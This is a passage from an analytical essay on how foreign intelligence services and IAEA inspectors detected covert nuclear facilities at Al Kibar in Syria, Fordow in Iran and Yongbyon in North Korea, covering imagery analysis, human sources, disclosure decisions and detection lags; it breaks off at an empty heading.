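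Hayden's staff first checked whether the pictures were genuine. They suspected that someone had edited the writing on a truck in one of them, but the others passed. They then had to prove that the pictures came from this building, since a photograph of a reactor vessel could have come from Yongbyon itself. With dozens of pictures, analysts could trace a path from a crawlspace beside the reactor to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct, and then find the same window and duct in the satellite images. They also built a computer model of the interior. When Syria demolished the ruins that October, the blast exposed reinforced concrete structures where they appeared in the model.

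Identifying the site required both types of image, because the satellite images didn't show what the building was for and the photographs taken inside didn't show where the reactor was.

Published accounts of how Israel got the photographs differ on the place, the date and the method. In the best-known account, published in the *New Yorker* in 2012, David Makovsky writes that Mossad agents entered the Vienna residence of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in early March 2007 while he was at an IAEA meeting. They copied the contents of a computer in under an hour, and Dagan took the results to Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, on March 8. *Der Spiegel* also reports that the pictures came from Othman, but in London. Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal also place the operation in London, but write that agents broke into the hotel room of a senior Syrian official,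 possibly Suleiman, and planted software on a laptop. They date it to July 2007, which is too late for pictures that Hayden saw in April. ABC News reported that Mossad had either planted a mole at the site or recruited a worker there, who supplied photographs and video. It dates this to the summer of 2007, which is also too late.

In August 2026, Yadlin told Al Sharq that in 2006 Israel knew perhaps "5 or 6 out of 100" of what there was to know about Syria's nuclear links with North Korea. He said the images came after "an operation with a Syrian scientist", which could describe a break-in or a recruitment about equally well. Dagan never told Hayden where the photographs came from, but the CIA guessed that Mossad had downloaded them from a careless scientist's computer.

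In all these accounts, Mossad got its proof through a Syrian with access to the secret, but they disagree about whether that person cooperated. An intelligence service can copy a careless official's laptop without finding an insider willing to take the risk of helping. The couriers and wax seals would have done little to prevent such copying if the head of the atomic energy commission was carrying pictures of the reactor around Europe.

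Mossad also needed a reason to choose this target. According to Yadlin and Siman-Tov, a military intelligence team raised the possibility of a reactor near the Euphrates, then spotted a suspicious building and identified people who might be running the project. Mossad began the operations in Europe only after that.

### Would the cooling pipes have given it away?

In the 2008 speech, Hayden argued that the CIA would soon have identified the reactor without the Israeli report. The CIA already found the building suspicious, and in the spring of 2007 Syria laid pipes to the river for a large cooling system. After that, he said, "there would have been little doubt this was a nuclear reactor."

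The officials at the briefing said the main reason they had not recognized the building as a reactor was that it had no visible cooling system. The pumps could carry away 25 megawatts of heat, which is much less than a large AI data center produces but far more than a warehouse needs to remove. American analysts also knew about the North Koreans.

But nobody can test Hayden's claim directly, because the photographs arrived in the same season as the pipes, so analysts who saw the pipes already knew the site was a reactor. Other accounts suggest that the water system was more ambiguous than Hayden allowed. In images from 2004, Kelley found the trace of an earlier pipeline running to Al Kibar from a water treatment plant in the desert, and nobody had taken it for a sign of a reactor. Oleson's chronology lists a cooling station on the river among the evidence analysts had while their conclusions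 were still uncertain.

A bigger problem is timing, because Syria did not finish the outside of the pipeline and pump house until early August 2007. American officials said the reactor then needed no more construction visible to satellites and might start at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely. The pipes would probably have put a reactor at the top of the CIA's list. They would have been less likely to satisfy President Bush, who had gone to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist and now told Hayden to "be sure". Relying on them would also have left very little time to act. Hayden had his agency's reputation to promote, and Lewis, who published the speech, was "inherently suspicious of such accounts".

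### Ruling out the alternatives

CIA analysts also used weak evidence by listing, for each possible purpose of the building, the facts that did not fit. An oil-fired power station would need fuel storage and turbines, and a water treatment or irrigation works would have pipes leading to its customers, but the site had none of these. A research reactor made little sense because Syria already had nuclear facilities better suited to research.

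This approach works well against a disguise. Syria had removed many of the signs of a reactor, so a search for those signs would find little. But it had not added signs of anything else, and the building had to have some purpose. One argument was weaker than it sounded, because officials cited the lack of power lines as evidence that the reactor was not meant to generate electricity, and Syria had buried its power lines. Officials also cited the lack of switching equipment, and that evidence does not depend on seeing the lines.

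The analysts then asked who the reactor was for. North Korea had promised to shut down Yongbyon and might have been building a secret replacement abroad. The analysts investigated this possibility thoroughly and rejected it, but did not publicly explain why. Hayden also gave the evidence to a "red team" of analysts who had not worked on the case and asked them to argue that the building was not a reactor. The red team reported that if it was not a reactor, it must be a fake one.

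The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. Officials could think of no other use for it, but they had not found a plant to extract the plutonium or a team designing a bomb. When reporters at the briefing asked where the fuel was supposed to come from, nobody would say. Bush concluded that the danger was not imminent and decided against an American strike, but Israel bombed the site.

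### Finding the site from a news report

Israel did not acknowledge the raid of September 6, 2007, until 2018. Leaks to the press soon suggested that the target had been a reactor like North Korea's. The Institute for Science and International Security bought a commercial satellite image, taken on August 10, of a large stretch of the Euphrates and searched it for a match.

In *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria* (2007), Albright and Brannan reported finding a tall square building with sides of about 47 meters, some 780 meters from the river, and what looked like a pump station on the bank directly to the west. The building's outer walls were about as long as those at Yongbyon. They estimated from the building's size that it held a reactor of 20 to 25 megawatts. American officials confirmed the main points six months later.

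But Albright and Brannan made the same kind of mistake as Acton. They noticed a faint square on the roof, 24 by 22 meters, and thought Syria might be about to build a raised section there like the one at Yongbyon. They judged that construction was not far enough along for a firm comparison. In fact the building was nearly finished, and the false roof hid the shape they were looking for.

An older Google Earth picture of the site showed the main building but no pump station. The two analysts wrote that without the pump station, the site's purpose would be very difficult to interpret. They succeeded with advantages a routine search would not have had. They knew the region and what kind of building to look for, and their picture dated from the last month before the raid. They still called the building only a possible reactor. According to NTI, other specialists, including ElBaradei at the IAEA,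 remained skeptical.

The United States made its case public on April 24, 2008, with the interior photographs and a video. The White House (2008) accused Syria of building a covert reactor that could produce plutonium. Officials said they had kept quiet for seven months because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate. They thought this risk had since fallen, and they hoped disclosure would put pressure on North Korea in nuclear talks.

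### Eighteen years of confirmation

The delay gave Syria time to destroy evidence. Often working at night, crews covered the wreck with tarpaulins and removed equipment. On October 10, 2007, they blew up what was left. They then buried it and put a new building on top. The IAEA complained in its 2011 report that nobody had told it about the site in time, and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

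Inspectors visited the site only once, in June 2008. They took environmental samples, as they had at Natanz, but sampling could reveal less here. Enriched uranium is proof of enrichment wherever it is found, but a gas-graphite reactor runs on natural uranium, so the isotopes in the dust would look ordinary. The inspectors did find a significant number of anthropogenic uranium particles, meaning that the uranium had been chemically processed. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely, given the particles' shape and distribution across the site. Uranium in munitions is also normally depleted, with less uranium-235 than natural uranium has.

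The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel, but neither was strong evidence of a reactor. The graphite particles were too small for a laboratory to tell whether they were pure enough for one, and stainless steel has many uses.

The water system was better evidence. Syria said that the building had been for missiles and that the area lacked the electricity and treated water for a reactor. Yet inspectors saw all the river pumps running, and the site had buried high-voltage equipment. Syria also said that the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometers to the east. Satellite images from before the raid showed pipes to the bombed building and another pipe leading from it back to the river downstream, but no connection between the pumps and the treatment plant. After the raid, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe to the treatment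 plant so that the site would match its account.

Syria refused further visits. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the site was very likely a reactor. Its board then declared Syria in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

Kelley, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thought that the agency had misunderstood the water supply. The pump house on the river stood about 60 meters below the building, so a power failure would have cut off the cooling at once, and the pumps would have fed raw, silty water into the heat exchangers. He thought no sensible engineer would design a reactor's main cooling system that way, and that the desert treatment plant was a more likely source. It had filters and reservoirs and was about 50 meters higher than the building, so water could keep flowing without pumps. Kelley also pointed out that none of the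 concrete samples contained barite, and that a destroyed reactor should have scattered far more graphite. He called for an independent review.

These were serious objections to the IAEA's reasoning, but they offered no other explanation for the building. Kelley accepted that it might have been a reactor in its early stages. The complaint about power failures did not account for an underground storage tank that American officials had described in 2008. Kelley also wrote that American intelligence had only low confidence that the building was a reactor, but that low confidence applied to the weapons program.

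The IAEA made little progress until the last year of Assad's rule. In 2024 it took samples at three other locations it suspected were linked to the reactor. At one, it found many particles of processed natural uranium, some of them consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step toward making fuel. Grossi reported the result to the board in September 2025 (Shetty 2025, *Arms Control Today*). By then Assad had fallen. The new government said it could not explain the particles, but it let the inspectors back in.

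In August 2026 excavators at Al Kibar uncovered the cooling system, and inspectors confirmed that it was consistent with a nuclear reactor. This answered the main doubt about the site's purpose, although the published accounts do not settle Kelley's question about which water source was primary. Zappei and Colborne (2026) report in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* that Grossi said the reactor had been almost complete, and that it was "very possible" the Assad government had set off explosions of its own to hinder an investigation.

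Inspectors also found the fuel that nobody could account for in 2008. At a separate site, they tore down walls and squeezed through narrow passages to reach boxes of uranium metal, as Grossi described in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, by Liechtenstein (2026). Of the 73 undeclared tons, 55 were finished fuel rods. A reactor like the one at Yongbyon holds about 50 tons, so Syria seems to have had a full load ready, or nearly so. It is hard to think of another use for that much natural uranium metal in clad rods, which makes the fuel stronger evidence than any of the particles.

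### The sites nobody bombed

The reactor was no use for weapons without plants to make its fuel and reprocess it, and governments had suspected some of the related sites for years. In 2008 an IAEA member state gave the agency the locations of three, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Assad's government kept inspectors out, and in 2011 the agency said it could not assess what the three sites were for. Later evidence supports the tip. Al Majalla, citing the Associated Press, reports that Syria had intended one of the three for reprocessing. The uranium particles suggest that another helped make fuel, and the IAEA now says that Syria did manufacture the reactor's fuel at its own plant. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations they visited on August 19, 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

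The IAEA did not know about the hidden fuel store until Syria reported it in a letter on July 17, 2026. A joint statement by Syria and the agency, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, says that Syria "acted on its own initiative". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), however, Israel had been watching a place called "Site 99" for two years and had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. American officials eventually raised it with the new Syrian government, which said it had not known that there was nuclear material there. Axios does not say outright that Site 99 is the place in the letter, but the dates match almost exactly. If it is, the new government reported the site because foreign intelligence services already knew about it.

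Those services had some details wrong. An American official told Axios that the material at Site 99 included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, and described the rest as "leftovers" from Al Kibar. The inspectors found fuel rods, and nobody has publicly established when Syria made them or who looked after them during the civil war.

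## Fordow: a tunnel watched for years before it was announced

American officials and their allies spent several years looking for another secret underground plant in Iran before they found Fordow. They thought such a plant was "the obvious option" for Iran, because inspectors would notice if it made weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, and if it threw them out, everyone would assume it was making a bomb. "And not surprisingly, we found one," an official told reporters in Pittsburgh on September 25, 2009, according to the White House transcript.

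That morning President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France had announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Their intelligence services had been watching the tunnel for about three years. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant in a short letter four days before the announcement.

### Missiles beside a mountain

Syria seems to have left Al Kibar without a fence or checkpoints so that it would look unimportant. At Fordow, Iran's air defenses helped give the site away. The CIA noticed in 2006 that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009), which draws on an interview with Leon Panetta, then the agency's director. Analysts wondered what the battery was protecting, and satellite images then showed heavy digging in the mountainside. At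 that point Fordow was one of several suspected sites. *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Deccan Herald, quotes a British official who likened the surveillance to "a stake-out of a building".

The MEK, the exile group behind the Natanz press conference, may have pointed to the mountain earlier. Gareth Porter, the journalist who had questioned the evidence from Iran's purchases, writes in ZNetwork that the group drew attention to the site in December 2005. The American accounts of the search do not credit the group.

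Analysts who expect a second plant know roughly what to look for, but they are also more likely to mistake a guarded tunnel for one. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some analysts thought Fordow had to be nuclear, while others warned that it could be a decoy to draw attention away from work elsewhere.

Satellite images could not settle what the tunnel at Fordow was for. At Natanz, a satellite had photographed the halls in an open pit, but at Fordow Iran dug the halls into the rock from the side. From above, a tunnel project is visible only as entrances, roads, heaps of broken rock and a few support buildings. Analysts can roughly estimate the size of the excavation from the rock, and the buildings may hint at the power and cooling inside. But an ammunition store can look much the same. Western agencies at first took the tunnel for military storage, according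 to a New York Times investigation reprinted as The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023).

Outside analysts had trouble finding the plant even after Obama's announcement, when they knew that it was underground, near Qom and on a military base. That day the Institute for Science and International Security published *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009), which showed two tunnel complexes, both in military compounds 30 to 40 kilometers from the city. Ogle Earth's *Iran nuclear site candidate satellite images from 2009* (2009) recounts how a blog had already picked one of them from public images. That was the wrong site. Two days later, after buying a new satellite image, the Institute chose the other site in *New Satellite Imagery of Suspected Gas Centrifuge Site Near Qom, Iran* (2009).

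### What the governments knew, and when

American officials told reporters that the plant would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, a number they could not have learned from pictures of a mountainside. They said that they had "multiple independent sources" and "excellent access", which the New York Times took to mean spies, in an article reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009). Panetta spoke of covert operations in the area but would not describe them, and Jacquard said that Western services had got into Iranian computers.

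The inspectors' findings are the best evidence that these sources were good. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), several governments gave the agency detailed information on the plant's design, and it was consistent with what inspectors found there a month later. So by September 2009 somebody had obtained the plans, or something close to them.

It is less clear how early the governments understood what they were watching. One official at the Pittsburgh briefing said they had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended the site as a secret centrifuge plant. But the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, issued the same day, says that high confidence came only "earlier this year". These statements can both be true, because an agency may doubt a spy's report that a tunnel will hold centrifuges, and nobody can check the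 report while the tunnel is bare rock. The official gave much the same explanation, saying the governments had waited until construction "caught up with that intent".

Still, "the very beginning" is hard to take literally if it means 2006. In a November 2007 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had probably not restarted covert enrichment work through at least the middle of that year. Porter (2009) argues that the agencies would not have written this if they already had evidence of a secret plant at Fordow. The New York Times investigation also contradicts the official, reporting that Western services did not know the tunnel's purpose until a British source revealed it in 2008. Most likely the agencies had suspicions in 2006 and 2007, a good source in 2008 and physical evidence in 2009. The official, who faced repeated questions about faulty intelligence on Iraq, had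 a motive to make the early suspicions sound firmer than they were.

### The British source

The Irish Times reports that in April 2008 a senior British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv and told the Israelis that Britain had a mole in Iran. The mole had revealed Fordow, among other secrets. The paper identifies the mole as Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defense minister whom Iran hanged for spying in January 2023.

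The evidence that Britain supplied the intelligence is fairly good. Three Western officials described the transfer, and a former senior German intelligence official said the intelligence soon reached other Western services. In 2019, Yoni Koren, a former chief of staff to Israel's defense minister, said on the record that the information on Fordow "shocked us" and that the British had people in places where Israel and the United States had none.

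The evidence that Akbari was the source is weaker. Anonymous Western officials say so, as do two anonymous Iranians with links to the Revolutionary Guard. The Iranians add that Russian intelligence helped Iran find out. Iran broadcast videos of Akbari confessing, but in an audio message obtained through the family, Akbari said the confession was coerced. The family denies that Akbari was a spy but accepts that many of the dates and events in the videos are right. Britain does not comment on intelligence matters.

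Akbari was well placed to know about the plant. According to IranWire's *Who Was Akbari, the Executed Ex-Defense Deputy Minister*, he was deputy to Ali Shamkhani, the defense minister. Iranian documents that came to light later show that the ministry was to take over part of Iran's enrichment work while Shamkhani was minister. But officials say Akbari began passing secrets to Britain in 2004, and the intelligence on Fordow arrived four years later. Perhaps he heard about the plant only after the project changed hands.

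### The decision to wait

A reporter in Pittsburgh asked why the governments had not spoken up years earlier, before the Iranian plant was nearly finished. An official replied that early disclosure would have been "a terrible mistake", because a facility at that stage "could have multiple uses". Iran could have shown inspectors an empty tunnel, said it was for storage and built the plant somewhere else. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, also said the government had waited to be sure of the site's purpose (Gilmore, 2009, *Gates*).

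The governments therefore waited to see what would be installed in the tunnel. In the spring of 2009, American agencies detected sensitive equipment going in. Almost no facility other than an enrichment plant needs mounting pads for 3,000 identical machines connected by pipes that carry gas.

The delay also suited American diplomacy. Obama hoped to negotiate with Iran and wanted to raise the site early in any talks. A Western diplomat told the Guardian that if the allies had gone public once Iran agreed to meet, they would have been accused of "torpedoing the process". The Europeans, however, pressed for disclosure at once, according to TIME.

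Waiting was fairly safe as long as the agencies could follow the work, and they judged that Iran could not start enriching before 2010. But the United States told the IAEA nothing about the site until Iran had written to the agency. Before the Natanz press conference, it had apparently given the IAEA that site's coordinates. Mohamed ElBaradei, who still headed the IAEA, was annoyed and demanded to know why he had not been told this time. Robert Einhorn, a State Department adviser, replied that the United States "had not been sure of the nature of the facility". Porter takes this exchange from ElBaradei's memoir and concludes that Washington was still uncertain in September 2009. That goes too far, given how well the briefing matched the plant. Einhorn may have been describing the earlier years, or looking for a polite excuse.

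### Five days in September

In late July Obama told American intelligence officials to prepare a joint briefing with the British and French in time for the UN General Assembly in September. It was meant for use if Iran refused to negotiate, news of the site leaked, or Iran disclosed the site on its own.

Iran sent its letter on Monday, September 21. It said it had "decided to construct" a new pilot plant to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, and that the plant was already under construction. It promised more information "in an appropriate and due time". IAEA officials told two of Obama's advisers about the letter in New York on Tuesday evening, and the president's national security team stayed up into the early hours deciding what to do.

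Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, about Fordow on Wednesday. The three intelligence services briefed the IAEA in Vienna on Thursday, and the leaders made their announcement on Friday. The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* puts the IAEA briefing on Wednesday. Fox News reported that agency officials in New York heard a first version that day, which probably explains the difference.

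### Why Iran wrote

The officials in Pittsburgh said that Iran had confessed because it had learned that the site was no longer secret. Porter has challenged this claim since that week, beginning with Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009). Porter's best evidence is the government's own question sheet, where the answer to why Iran decided to reveal the plant at that time is "We do not know." The intelligence agencies drafted that answer, so the officials were more certain than the analysts whose work they were describing. The U.S. government talking points also suggest only that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the letter.

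Nobody has published proof that Iran knew the site had been discovered. Newspapers that spoke to officials that week gave different dates for when Washington learned that Iran knew. The New York Times said late spring, and the Washington Post said early September. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official who was then on the staff of the Senate intelligence committee, told Porter that the evidence was "all circumstantial". Analysts had been suspicious because the letter looked hurriedly put together.

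Porter thinks Iran wanted a stronger position at the talks, which were ten days away. A detail in the IAEA's November report lends this some support. On September 22, the day after the Fordow letter, Iran sent the agency design information it had requested in December 2007 for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin. In both letters Iran presented the information as voluntary cooperation. Somebody in Tehran had apparently decided to clear up several reporting problems together before the meeting.

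But Porter also argues, less convincingly, that Iran could not have been counting on secrecy, since it must have known that satellites were watching the mountain. Iran could assume that the Americans had seen the tunnel and still hope that they took it for a storage site, as they apparently had. Iran may also have had reason to think that its secrets were leaking. In 2008 it had arrested Akbari, the former deputy minister, on suspicion of spying for Britain and held him for four months. If he was the source, the authorities had come close to finding the leak a year before the letter, although they closed the case. Fear of exposure and the approaching talks could both have played a part, and the published evidence does not show which mattered more.

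### Inside the mountain

IAEA inspectors visited Fordow on October 26 and 27 and saw every part of it. The plant was laid out for sixteen cascades, or about 3,000 centrifuges. Mounting pads, pipes, cables and chemical traps were in place but not connected. There were no centrifuges, contrary to a Fox News description of "a cluster of 3,000 connected centrifuges". A building outside held transformers and water chillers. The inspectors took environmental samples, but the pipework was better evidence because Iran said it had never brought nuclear material into the plant.

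ElBaradei told the New York Times that the inspectors had found "nothing to be worried about" and called the site "a hole in a mountain" (quoted in Uskowi on Iran, 2009). In its report of November 16, however, the agency said that it had questions about the plant's purpose and that Iran's late declaration made it harder to believe there were no other hidden plants.

Fordow's five stages did not come one at a time. The missile battery was both cue and location, because it stood at the site.

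| Stage | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 2006 | Anti-aircraft missiles and digging, noticed by agencies already looking for a second plant |
| Location | 2006 | The same observations |
| Identification | 2008 to early 2009 | Reportedly a British human source, then equipment going into the tunnel |
| Disclosure | September 21 to 25, 2009 | Iran's letter to the IAEA, then the announcement in Pittsburgh |
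| Confirmation | October 26 and 27, 2009 | Inspectors examined the pipework and layout |

The visit did not settle what the plant was for. Iran described it as a reserve in case someone bombed Natanz. American officials thought it was too small to fuel a power reactor but big enough to enrich uranium for a bomb or two a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued that Fordow on its own was poorly suited to fueling a reactor or making bombs, was too small to be much of a reserve, and would make sense only if Iran planned to add capacity with better machines or more plants. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that Fordow could make up to twice as much weapons-grade uranium as the Federation had estimated, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).

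### Did Iran have to report it?

On March 29, 2007, Iran announced that it was dropping the stricter reporting rule it had accepted in 2003 and returning to the old one, which required only 180 days' notice before nuclear material arrived. The letter was early under the old rule. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said the country had given 18 months' notice and deserved appreciation.

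The IAEA replied that Iran could not drop the rule by itself. Its legal adviser had stated in March 2009 that both parties had to agree to any change. Iran told the agency that its Atomic Energy Organization received the site in the second half of 2007 and then started construction. On the IAEA's view, the exact start date did not matter, because even by Iran's account it should have reported the decision to build the plant then.

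The Americans also argued that work on the plant began before March 2007, when Iran still accepted the stricter rule. Satellite images could not quite prove this. Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, found no construction in an image from June 10, 2006, and a lot of it in one from June 17, 2007. March 2007 falls between the two. The IAEA had images of work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, earlier than the date Iran gave for the enrichment plant. But Iran said it had converted an existing military tunnel, and images of digging do not show who ordered it or what it was for.

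Porter suggests that Iran had an innocent reason for changing the rule, which was fear of an American attack. The United States had been hinting at one, and on March 27, 2007, it began a naval exercise in the Gulf with two aircraft carriers. Iran wrote to the IAEA two days later. A politician from a pro-government party said that "we should not volunteer information regarding our nuclear sites", because the Americans might misuse it. The fear was reasonable. The U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (2025) reports that an American officer who specialized in underground targets began studying the mountain in 2009, and that he and a colleague worked on it for 15 years before the bombing of June 2025. But Iran's secrecy about the design also kept the plant hidden from inspectors.

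Accounts differed on how serious the breach was. At the briefing an American official called it "obviously a violation of their safeguards agreement". The IAEA said more narrowly that Iran's silence was inconsistent with its obligations under the agreement's Subsidiary Arrangements. Porter argued in Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) that Iran had a legal case that it had complied with the agreement itself. But the UN Security Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment-related work, whether reported or not.

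### What the archive showed

In early 2018 Israel seized a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents. On April 30 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed a diagram of a tunnel complex from the archive. A day later, *It Fits! Qom Site Layout* (Albright and Pabian, 2018) laid the diagram over satellite images of Fordow and found that the entrances matched.

The match alone is weak evidence that the diagram is old, because anyone could have copied the entrances from images published in 2009. A photograph in the archive is better evidence. It shows Fordow's support buildings under construction, and *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* uses satellite imagery to date it to 2004 or earlier. The archive gives the project's code name, Al Ghadir, and places it in the Amad Plan, Iran's early-2000s program to build five nuclear weapons. Construction began as early as 2002, five years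 before the date Iran gave the IAEA.

The documents also help to explain the plant's size. A draft order transferred to the Defense Ministry the job of enriching uranium from 3 percent to over 90 percent, so Al Ghadir would have started with uranium already enriched at another plant. Much of the work of enrichment is in reaching 3 percent, so starting there instead of with natural uranium roughly triples what a given number of centrifuges can produce. Iran expected the plant to produce enough for one or two weapons a year, close to what American officials had estimated in 2009.

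The archive does not show what Iran intended after it reorganized the weapons program in 2003 and later transferred the site to its Atomic Energy Organization. American intelligence judged that the program had stopped in 2003, and the 2009 question sheet repeated that judgment. Albright and colleagues think that Iran scaled the program down and kept the plant's original purpose. They rely on what some inspectors saw in October 2009, which the IAEA did not publish at the time. One hall had piping suited to making reactor fuel. In the other, workers were removing all the piping and cutting away rock to make room for larger feed equipment. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium gas. Some inspectors suspected that the hall had been meant for weapons-grade uranium, which requires smaller feed containers to avoid an accidental chain reaction.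 Albright and colleagues find this the most convincing explanation but acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it. Iran still denies that it ever designed the plant for anything but low-enriched uranium.

As far as Albright and colleagues can tell, neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA had heard of Al Ghadir before 2018, so they missed the project during the years when it belonged, at least on paper, to a weapons program. Yet its tunnel entrances were visible in satellite pictures from June 2004 and March 2005 that anyone could later view on Google Earth. The Institute for Science and International Security examined those pictures in 2009, in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed*, and thought the early tunneling might have been unrelated to enrichment.

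## Missed sites, false alarms and the limits of the nuclear record

Foreign governments found Natanz, Al Kibar and Fordow before any of them began operating. But these cases are famous because the searches succeeded, so they cannot show how often such searches fail. Even these three searches took very different lengths of time. In the table, "private discovery" means when a foreign government first thought a site was probably nuclear. At Al Kibar and Fordow, that came years after someone first noticed the site.

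| Site | Construction began | Private discovery | Lag to private discovery | Disclosure | Lag to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2000 | Late 2001 to mid-2002 | 1–2 years | August 2002 | About 2 years |
| Al Kibar | April to August 2001 | March 2007 | 5½–6 years | September 2007 (first leaks) to April 2008 (US briefing) | 6–7 years |
| Fordow, from the first tunneling | 2002 to 2004 | 2008 to early 2009 | 4–7 years | September 2009 | 5–8 years |
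| Fordow, from the date Iran gave | Second half of 2007 | 2008 to early 2009 | Under 2 years | September 2009 | About 2 years |

Fordow has two rows because the date Iran gave the IAEA is several years later than the one in Iran's own archive.

The known lags are also biased toward short ones, so their average will be too low. If a state built an underground enrichment plant in 2005 and nobody has noticed it, the lag is already 21 years, but it is missing from the table.

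### Iraq and the hall at Yongbyon

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear complex, near Baghdad. They checked the fuel for Iraq's declared research reactors, and it was all there. Iraqi engineers were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings at the complex, but inspectors had little power to look inside buildings that Iraq had not declared.

Foreign intelligence services could look anywhere, but they mostly expected centrifuges, for which Iraq was buying parts abroad. Iraq's largest effort instead used calutrons, machines with powerful electromagnets that bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter isotope lands in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and then abandoned the method as inefficient, and few analysts thought anyone would revive it. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft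 bombed the calutron plant at Tarmiya without knowing what it was. Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq's defeat, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

Allison and Herzog write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that the safeguards system largely missed the Iraqi program. According to Baker, Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under ordinary safeguards agreements without the IAEA noticing. The agency missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea as well.

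Israel's failure to detect Libya's purchase of centrifuge technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network may have helped to expose Al Kibar. According to a book that Bowen, Dover and Goodman cite in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, Israel then reviewed all its intelligence on nuclear work in the region, and the review led it to the Syrian reactor.

Outsiders missed North Korea's centrifuge plant even though they suspected the right technology and were photographing the right place. American intelligence had suspected a centrifuge program since the late 1990s, and in 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant, according to Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program*. North Korea denied it for years.

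On November 12, 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues a centrifuge plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) writes that he had expected at most a few small cascades. Through an observation window he saw two long halls with more than a thousand centrifuges, and the chief engineer said there were 2,000. At the capacity the engineer gave, the plant could each year make up to two tons of reactor fuel or, with the cascades rearranged, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for a bomb or two.

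Hecker had visited the same building in February 2008, when it was a fuel rod workshop. The North Koreans said they began converting it in April 2009, the month they expelled foreign inspectors. Commercial satellites recorded some of the work. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) describes construction starting that summer on a hall 120 meters long and 15 meters wide, with a bright blue roof.

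Analysts could see the hall but did not know what it was until Hecker, who had been inside, described it. On November 18, 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security published *New Satellite Imagery of Yongbyon Shows Construction Progress* (2010), which concentrated on a new reactor in an image from November 4. Hecker's report came out two days later and mentioned the blue roof. The day after that, the Institute released a November 4 image and pointed out the enrichment building, according to Kyodo's *Satellite image shows suspected N. Korean uranium enrichment facility* (2010).

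Several things made the hall easy to overlook. Unlike Iran at Natanz, North Korea did not dig a pit, and a renovated building in a fuel fabrication complex was not unusual. Most analysts also thought the program was much smaller than it was. In his report, Hecker described the plant as "undetected in the middle of the Yongbyon fuel fabrication site", though he could not say what intelligence agencies might have known in secret.

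Counting from the start of the conversion, discovery took only nineteen months, about as long as at Natanz, and it was that quick only because North Korea chose to show the plant to visitors.

The hall also pointed to another site that outsiders had missed. North Korea had announced success in enrichment on September 4, 2009, before the building could have been ready. *North Korea from 30000 feet*, an article that sets out Hecker's argument, concludes that the work must have happened at a different facility. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) publicly named a candidate, Kangsong, with significant uncertainties. It also reported that, according to officials, more than half of the North Korean nuclear sites known to intelligence agencies were outside Yongbyon.

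New buildings are easier to detect than conversions of existing ones. Analysts could trace the construction of another suspected enrichment plant at Yongbyon back to a grid of holes in the ground in an image from December 9, 2024, according to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025).

### Suspicions that went nowhere

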